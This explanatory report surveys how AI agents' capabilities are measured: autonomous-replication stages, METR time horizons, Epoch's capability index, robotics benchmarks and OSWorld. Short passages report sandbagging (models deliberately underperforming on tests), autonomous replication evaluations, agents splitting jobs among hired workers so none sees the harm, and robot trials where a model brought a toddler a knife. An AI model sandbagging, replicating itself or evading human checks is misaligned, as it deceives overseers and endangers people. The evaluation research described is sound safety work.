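An agent that passes a test of every part may still fail to bring about the whole outcome. Suppose replication has four stages and an agent succeeds at each one 60% of the time, similar to the best models' overall rate on RepliBench. If the stages are independent, it completes all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). If it can attempt each stage three times, its chance of success rises to about 94% per stage and 77% overall. Which figure is more realistic depends largely on whether a failed attempt alerts somebody, and separate tests of each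 stage don't measure that.

Testers can partly solve this problem by simulating the whole sequence. UK AISI does this for cyberattacks, and in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. Passing a set of separate tests doesn't prove that an agent could cause the harm, but defenders of such tests can reply that a false alarm does less damage than a missed warning. For severe harms, that is a good reason to apply safeguards early.

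An agent that fails at one part of a harmful task may still be unsafe. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply the missing skill. Kinniment and colleagues included the dog-counting task partly for this reason. They expected a successful agent to find suitable software or ask a person.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found none in which a model reasoned about deliberately underperforming, although the search could have missed a model that didn't write down its intentions.

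To avoid being misled by a failure, Google DeepMind tries to use suitable scaffolds and computing time, and sets "alert thresholds" that should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. Some missing abilities are harder to replace than others. A criminal can lend an agent a bank account, but an agent that can't tell when its plan is failing would need constant supervision, so it wouldn't be replicating autonomously.

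Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks with different obstacles so that a single improvement wouldn't change all the results at once. This variety gives people time to prepare only if agents acquire the skills at different times. If the skills improve together, agents could go from failing most of the tasks to passing most of them within one generation of models.

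## Single measures of overall capability, and whether skills rise together

If agents gain most of their skills together, a forecaster may not need to track each skill separately. One number could measure agents' overall progress, and it would be easier to plot and extrapolate than ten. It could also stay useful longer than any single benchmark, since testers can add harder tests to the same scale when the old ones saturate. Combining many tests also reduces the effect of luck on the result.

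The events team can't tell from a single overall score whether the venue agent is more likely to misread a price or forget a deadline. How much that matters depends on whether agents that are good at one thing are usually good at others.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the idea of a single measure to its limit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a sum:

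Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent therefore scores well by collecting rewards in many environments, particularly simple ones.

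Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value, which makes it hard to build a practical test.

The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance across many environments but rejects that justification. Describing a world with venues, customers and booking forms would take a very long program, so that world would get a tiny weight and skill at booking rooms would add almost nothing to the score. More recent measures use tests that people have run instead of all possible environments.

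### From human times to a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

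Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

In this formula, *t* is the human time, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the result is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the value of β.

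For example, imagine an agent that attempts 15 tasks of each length, six times each, with these results:

| Human time | Successes out of 90 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 72 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 60 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 45 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 30 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 18 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 10 | 11% |

The curve with β = 1 fits these results exactly. Each time task length doubles, the odds of success halve, falling from 8:1 at 15 minutes to 1:8 at 16 hours. The 50% time horizon is two hours, and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If a new agent a year later has a 50% horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled twice, so its doubling time is six months.

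A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Booking sixty rooms at ten minutes each counts as a ten-minute task done sixty times, not a ten-hour task, because sixty people could share the work.

A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly makes tasks hard for agents, and retrying would help mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

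### Longer tasks and a faster trend

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using more tasks and different testing software.

| | Original | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
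| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33 models, so the two doubling times come from slightly different sets of models. For models with both estimates, METR attributes the differences mainly to the change in tasks and random variation between runs. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which made the trend steeper.

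Long tasks are expensive to build and check, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest. When the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* came out in spring 2026, the longest horizon was 12 hours, close to the most the tasks could measure. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent passes nearly every task, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond the data, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape METR assumes for the curve.

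METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

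Judgement seems to be improving too, from a lower starting point. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal ratings, though, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

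If every estimate of how long tasks take people is wrong by the same factor, the number of times the horizon doubles stays the same. For example, a horizon that grows from one hour to four doubles twice. If every task really takes people twice as long as estimated, the horizon grows from two hours to eight, which is still two doublings. But an error that affects only long tasks would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

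A time horizon also depends on how the model is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) and put its horizon at between eight minutes and an hour. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028, so a trend can change even when the test conditions stay the same.

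### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines existing benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The main obstacle is that testers have rarely run models from different years on the same benchmarks. A 2023 model may have no score on a new benchmark, and testers have little reason to run a new model on a saturated one.

The method estimates an ability for each model, along with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It relates them through this formula:

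Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the same kind of curve that Zhou and colleagues fit for each mental ability. Here *C* is the model's overall ability, and *D* and *s* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch first rescales the results so that random guessing scores zero. The next table shows two imaginary benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140.

| Model's ability | Score with a slope of 0.1 | Score with a slope of 0.3 |
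|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | Under 1% |
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 73% | 95% |
| 160 | 88% | Over 99% |

The steeper benchmark separates models near 140 very well but soon saturates. The other is useful over a wider range.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. Models scored on several tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 73% on an old test and model B scores 88%. On a newer, harder test, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is 10 points above A and C is 10 points above B, so C is 20 points above A. With real data the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many overlapping results. Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

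Only differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model's index can shift when new results arrive for other models.

The index shares some weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train for popular tests and publish only flattering results, though Epoch limits this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent AI capability, notes that the index takes a model's best score on each benchmark across different settings. The index is therefore closer to what a model can do with good elicitation than to what an ordinary user will get. *A Rosetta Stone for AI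 Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adds that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

The index agrees well with measures built from other tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index based on a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The two indexes also gave estimates within 3% of each other for how fast models lose demand as the best competitors improve. The choice of benchmarks apparently matters little for broad comparisons, which would be expected if most benchmarks reflect the same underlying ability.

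### Why benchmark scores rise together

Benchmarks rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

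Earlier researchers had found the same pattern using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. In 2023, Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* attributed 85% of the variation in scores to a single factor. Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, from the same year, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) also found that a few dimensions captured most of the differences between models. These studies analysed scores from language models that are now obsolete, mostly on text questions rather than agents' tasks.

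Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the exercise with newer benchmarks, including several for agents. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation, then another that explains the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it roughly measures how well a model does across all the benchmarks.

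The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*, relative to their results in video understanding and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", while GPT-5 was at the other end. After overall strength, the clearest difference between the models was partly in how well they worked as agents, so a general index could miss some of what matters most when choosing an agent.

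Both findings need some caution. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data using the scores of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Comparing models released years apart also inflates correlations because, as Epoch points out, such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, even though learning more words doesn't make a child taller.

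Epoch contrasts two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on programming agents and that focus did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to pay for separate data on each industry if one general improvement raised every skill. This evidence isn't conclusive, since training on specialised data might also improve general ability.

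### Gaps between kinds of work

OpenAI's figures on its own research seem to show that skills are separate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

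The gap of 54 percentage points between monitoring and inference code matters a great deal to anyone assigning work to these agents. It is weaker evidence that the two tasks draw on separate abilities, because a single ability would produce the same gap if inference code were harder. In Epoch's formula, with a slope of 0.1, the gap would correspond to inference code being about 24 points more difficult than monitoring.

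If the models' order changed from one task to another, it would be much harder to explain their results by a single ability. If one model were better at monitoring and another at inference code, no single number could rank them correctly on both. Success rates for one company's agents in one month cannot show whether the order changes in this way.

METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. At 131 days per doubling, a hundredfold gap amounts to almost two and a half years of progress, so skills that rise together can still reach a useful level years apart. This supports using a single number to track the pace of progress, but not to decide which jobs an agent can do.

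Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam converted the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into time horizons and compared them with horizons based on the companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Since the agents also completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, task length seems to explain only a modest part of their failures.

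METR has never presented its time horizons as a measure of whole jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, while employees' tasks often depend on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when assessors judge the work as a whole.

One objection Naam discusses is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests had no solution, even a perfect agent could not reach 80% success at any length, so impossible tasks could make the internal horizons considerably shorter. Naam's comparison also relies on converting one scale into another, since METR did not measure those models directly. The exact ratios are doubtful, but the warning against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment is sound.

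### Scales without natural units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to single measures, arguing that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each extra unit always represents the same improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on it. A researcher needs an interval scale to tell whether progress is speeding up.

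A percentage on a benchmark depends on how many easy and hard questions its makers included. An index such as ECI seems better because it adjusts for difficulty, but the distances between its scores depend on the curve Epoch assumes. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, though the models might stay in the same order.

Some indexes have units with a precise statistical meaning. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, adapts Epoch's method so that 10 points equal one logit, a unit of log-odds. An agent has a 50% chance of passing a task at its own level, 73% if it is 10 points above the task and 88% if it is 20 points above. Lewis anticipates this defence and argues that equal steps in the odds of beating someone in a mathematics test need not be equal steps in mathematical ability. Lewis's example uses the same three percentages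 for one person's chances of beating another.

Hours seem more natural than index points because they have a meaning outside the test. But they measure human work rather than the agent's skill, and nothing guarantees that going from one hour to two is the same improvement as going from 100 hours to 101, or to 200. When ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. If that relationship held, three yearly models might have these scores:

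| Year | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 140 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 150 | 16 hours |

The index rises by 10 points each year, so progress looks steady. For the same models, the gain measured in hours is three in the first year and 12 in the second, so progress looks four times as fast in the second. On a logarithmic scale of hours, it looks steady again.

The choice of scale now matters for regulating AI because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on AECI, an index Anthropic uses, had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than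 before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check METR's wider conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lewis's objection applies to a figure like 1.9. The figure would rise if the upper end of the index were stretched and fall if it were compressed. Epoch maintains that a change in ECI's slope indicates faster or slower progress, even though the slope itself has no meaning. That is true only if the scale's intervals are sound. A claim of acceleration would be more convincing if the acceleration also appeared in other reasonable measures, such as the logarithm of the time horizon or success at real research tasks.

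Many uses don't need equal intervals. A buyer comparing two models needs to know only which ranks higher. A forecaster can use the trend in time horizons to estimate when agents will complete week-long software projects half the time, without deciding whether each doubling is an equal gain in skill. The forecast does assume that the trend will continue and that the projects resemble METR's tasks.

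### Choosing between one number and several

Testing models released within a few months of one another would largely remove the effect of time. If the same models still ranked highest on unrelated tests, that would support using a single number. Several numbers would be better if the ranking differed between kinds of test and those differences persisted when testers repeated the runs.

Epoch suggests building a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. It acknowledges that researchers rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. It also notes that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which could make skills look more separate than they are.

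A training experiment would test the cause more directly. A developer could train copies of one model on different skills, such as programming and negotiation, and test every copy on both. If training in either skill consistently improved the other, that would support the deep explanation, whereas improvement only in the trained skill would support the contingent one.

Deployers can run a simpler test by checking whether additional scores improve their predictions. Epoch already calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 can have a mathematics index of 160, which means it does as well at mathematics as a model with a higher general index would be expected to. The events team could compare several agents with the same general index and see whether a second score, perhaps for office work, predicts which of them books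 the right room. If it does, the team should use both scores.

For now, the correlations justify using one number to follow progress over several years, when differences between generations of models are large. That number is not a sound basis for choosing between models of the same generation, or for assuming that an agent with a long time horizon on software tasks also has good judgement. Long-range forecasts depend on why skills rise together. If the cause is deep, one breakthrough could raise every skill at once. If it is contingent, skills would keep rising together only while developers kept paying to train each of them, and a fall in investment could leave the less profitable ones behind.

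## Whether physical action belongs in the measure

Researchers disagree sharply about whether to count skills that need a body, and whether skills rise together depends partly on which ones they count. Robots have long lagged behind software agents, so an overall score that includes physical action will usually be lower than one that excludes it.

### Minds and bodies in definitions of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank AI systems from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, to "superhuman". They judge how general a system is by the range of non-physical tasks it can do. They think physical skill would make a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They point out that most definitions of AGI concern mental tasks and that physical capabilities seemed to be lagging.

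The lag is a poor reason to leave physical action out, because people tracking progress need to know what is still missing. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch for a better reason. They want to measure the mind, not the quality of its moving parts or sensors. A clever model could drop plates just because its robot arm has a weak grip.

Those who include physical action base the measure on what people can do. An online essay, *embodiment is indispensable for agi*, takes AGI to mean matching people in every respect, including physical work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which seems to cover nursing and plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it had closed its robotics division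 in 2021, but the company has since returned to robotics.

The OECD gives robotics and object handling their own scales, partly to compare AI with the demands of jobs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count physical effects to judge how strictly to regulate an agent. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, makes embodiment one of ten axes and combines them into one index with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a system that scored 0.8 on nine axes and 0.1 on embodiment would get about 0.65. A zero on embodiment would make the whole index zero, a problem shared by the geometric mean proposed for the AGI score.

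Scoring physical action separately avoids most of this dispute. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2023 levels, list motor control and computer control as ways of producing actions. They also separate carrying out an action from choosing it. Readers can ignore the motor score if they care only about mental abilities, or start with it if they plan to automate a warehouse.

### The parts of a physical task

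Suppose the venue agent must use a robot to set out forty chairs. The job has several parts, which researchers can test separately.

| Part | Setting out the chairs | A test of this part |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving a scene | Seeing where the chairs are and how far away | Noticing from a camera image that the robot has not turned far enough |
| Planning | Choosing an order that keeps the doorway clear | Working out every movement in advance from a map of a corridor |
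| Moving about | Walking around the tables | Finding and reaching a table marked with a blue X |
| Handling objects | Gripping a chair and putting it down | Putting a plate on a stove |
| Directing a robot through code | Writing a program that repeats the job for each row | Writing a program that keeps a four-legged robot upright |

These tests come from *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published in July. The models controlled several robots, mostly in simulation. Sometimes a model set the force of each motor, either directly or by writing a program. At other times it gave simple commands to a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns a command such as "forward" into coordinated joint movements.

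The method of control mattered as much as the model. When models controlled a simulated arm directly, the best one completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. On ten of those tasks, Berman and colleagues added a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. This raised the best model's success rate from 6% to 32% without any change to the model. Models could guide a four-legged robot through simple spaces when a pretrained policy handled the walking, but no model got a simulated humanoid off the floor without a pretrained policy.

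Skill at one part of a physical task doesn't guarantee skill at another. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, four general-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly with both hands once the testers told it to hold the handles.

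Language models can make up for some of their weakness at handling objects by writing code. Robot makers usually train a robot by having a person operate it through a task hundreds of times, according to an interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) instead lets an agent write a program, watch it fail and revise it, with no demonstrations. The same skill can help people program robots. In Anthropic's Project Fetch (2025), two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts programmed a robot dog, and the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed.

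### Results from late 2026

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

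GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes: walking to a goal, playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The other 21 came from 50 attempts at moving a chess piece, shelving a box, loading a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. No model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The dishwasher was nearly as hard, with five dishes in the rack after 90 attempts across all the models. Astra's total therefore depends as much on the mix of tasks as on Astra itself, and replacing the piano with a second laundry task would have lowered it considerably.

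Results on real robots also improved quickly. Ember-0, a test from the robotics company XDOF, has 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 trials of each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines robot benchmarks into an index on which every 400 points multiplies a system's odds of outscoring a rival by ten. The leading system's odds of beating π0, the top system of October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Much of the recent rise came from two models that added 281 points in eight days, roughly a fivefold increase in the odds. Because the faster period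 covers only three months and includes this one large jump, it is weak evidence for a new trend.

A language model that beats π0 is still far from useful. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully finished one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, most of which was spent on failed attempts. Playground calculates that if the model finished nine in ten, the cost per completed task would fall to about $12, even if each attempt cost the same.

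Robots already do some narrower jobs reliably. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, which may still be too low for a busy factory. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that roboticists put the reliability of comparable warehouse systems above 99%. The review found in February 2026 that companies were using robots commercially to deliver food and inspect remote equipment, but that most handling and assembly tasks remained in the laboratory.

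There is far more evidence about driving. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference over so many miles. But this is the company's own analysis, it depends on which human drivers count as comparable, and it covers only the places and conditions where Waymo operates. Also in November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. A good safety record doesn't show that a car can cope with every unusual situation, and it isn't evidence of an ability to handle objects.

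### Why robot results are hard to compare

Models can rank differently on different robots. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 79 points, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75 on an earlier test with real robot arms. On the simulated humanoid, where failed attempts can earn partial credit, the same models scored 71, 53.7 and 57.5, which moved Sol from second to third. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to the robot's body.

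Simulation also removes some of the difficulty. In their tests of direct control, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model decided what to do. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one every two seconds. Pausing is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if it were faster, but a real robot would fall over while the model was deciding.

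Real buildings also contain things a simulation may leave out. In one of the few trials with a physical robot dog, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until the researchers stopped it. None of the models they tried could complete one loop of the office corridors.

Physical trials are slow, so testers often run only a few. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The success rates clearly differ between the two tasks, but 20 attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely. For example, 19 successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

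Demonstrations are even harder to interpret. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that opened a door with a key but had apparently trained on that lock. They advise against assuming that a skill transfers to new objects or rooms unless somebody has tested it.

In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench (2025), models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of delivering butter. The best model averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people. Those models are now old, but newer tests would also benefit from a human baseline.

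### Acting through other people's hands

An agent can affect the physical world without a robot. The venue agent can get forty chairs set out by asking for them in its email to the venue. No model could load the simulated washing machine, but an agent with a payment card could book a laundry service. Mona, the café agent, ordered its unsuitable supplies without physically handling them.

Agents can use other people's machines in much the same way. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude has planned a route for a rover on Mars. Some laboratories accept instructions over the internet and run experiments with their own equipment and staff, so an agent with an account could have a substance made or tested without any skill at handling glassware. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that agents may soon be able to use any robot, and any device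 connected to the internet, as a tool.

A test of whether an agent can get physical work done by hiring people would measure different skills from a robot benchmark. The agent has to find somebody suitable, write clear instructions, pay, and check the work remotely. Much of this is ordinary communication, and the rest is access to money and accounts. A list with a single entry for "physical action" would give the same low score to an agent that can do all of this and one that can do none of it.

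Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix counts effects an agent has through people, but gives them one point less than direct physical effects. The discount is reasonable because a worker can refuse an order, question it or call the police. This protection is weaker when an agent splits a job between several people who each see only a harmless part, or when workers don't know enough to recognise the danger.

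### Injury, and harm without a robot

Physical mistakes are often harder to undo than digital ones, because a company can't reverse an injury the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup. People may also have little time to step in. During one of Anthropic's trials, the robot dog caught its leg in a small bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before anyone stopped it. A heavier machine could have hurt somebody in that time.

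An agent that behaves well in text may not behave well when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models' written answers were nearly always safe and honest. When controlling the robot, the models often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. Still, the result is a strong reason to test perception and safety together on any agent that will control a robot.

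Weak robotics should not be treated as a limit on the damage an agent can do, because fraud and cyberattacks require no physical action by the agent. An attack on the computers that run a water works or a hospital can injure people through equipment that is already there. The companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly concern help that a model gives to people, who can do the physical work themselves.

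Poor robotics limits how far agents can operate without people. People still have to replace failed computers, repair power lines and unload lorries, and they can stop working. Risk assessors therefore have reason to track robot skills even while most of the danger comes through software and human helpers, because better robots would gradually remove that check.

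## Whether computer and information skills shown in tests carry over to ordinary use

An agent without a robot or hired helpers affects the world through software, and most of its decisions depend on information it has looked up. The venue agent has to use the booking forms and find out which rooms exist. Models now score high on the best-known tests of both skills. Claude Fable 5 completes 86% of a set of desktop tasks, and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, answers 88% of a set of questions that people wrote so that ordinary searching would fail. But when Epoch AI tried leading models on its own employees' work in autumn 2026, none met the standard it sets for staff, so high test scores may not mean that agents are ready to do most office work unaided.

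### How OSWorld tests software use

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a real operating system. The system runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, so an agent's mistakes can't damage anything outside it and testers can easily restore the starting state. The 369 tasks use everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, LibreOffice spreadsheet, Thunderbird email program and GIMP image editor.

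At the start of a task, a setup program loads files and opens windows, because people often want help with work they have already started. The agent receives an instruction and a picture of the screen, sometimes with a text description of the buttons and menus. It responds with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at a particular point, and receives a new picture. This continues until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a limit on steps.

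A script written for that task then inspects the computer. For example, if the agent was told to delete Amazon's cookies (small files that a website leaves in a browser), the script checks whether any remain. Some tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those only by declaring them impossible.

The script checks the result, so an agent can reach it by any route. Some earlier tests compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration and penalised agents that completed the task correctly in a different way. However, a script checks only what its author thought of.

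In 2024 the best model completed about 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, compared with about 72% for people. Models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated themselves or got stuck when an unexpected window opened. The builders later released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, it fixes faults that users had reported, and the maintainers run the official tests themselves under consistent settings. Gentic.news reports more than 300 fixes, which would be close to one per task.

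| Test | Who attempted it | Completed | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
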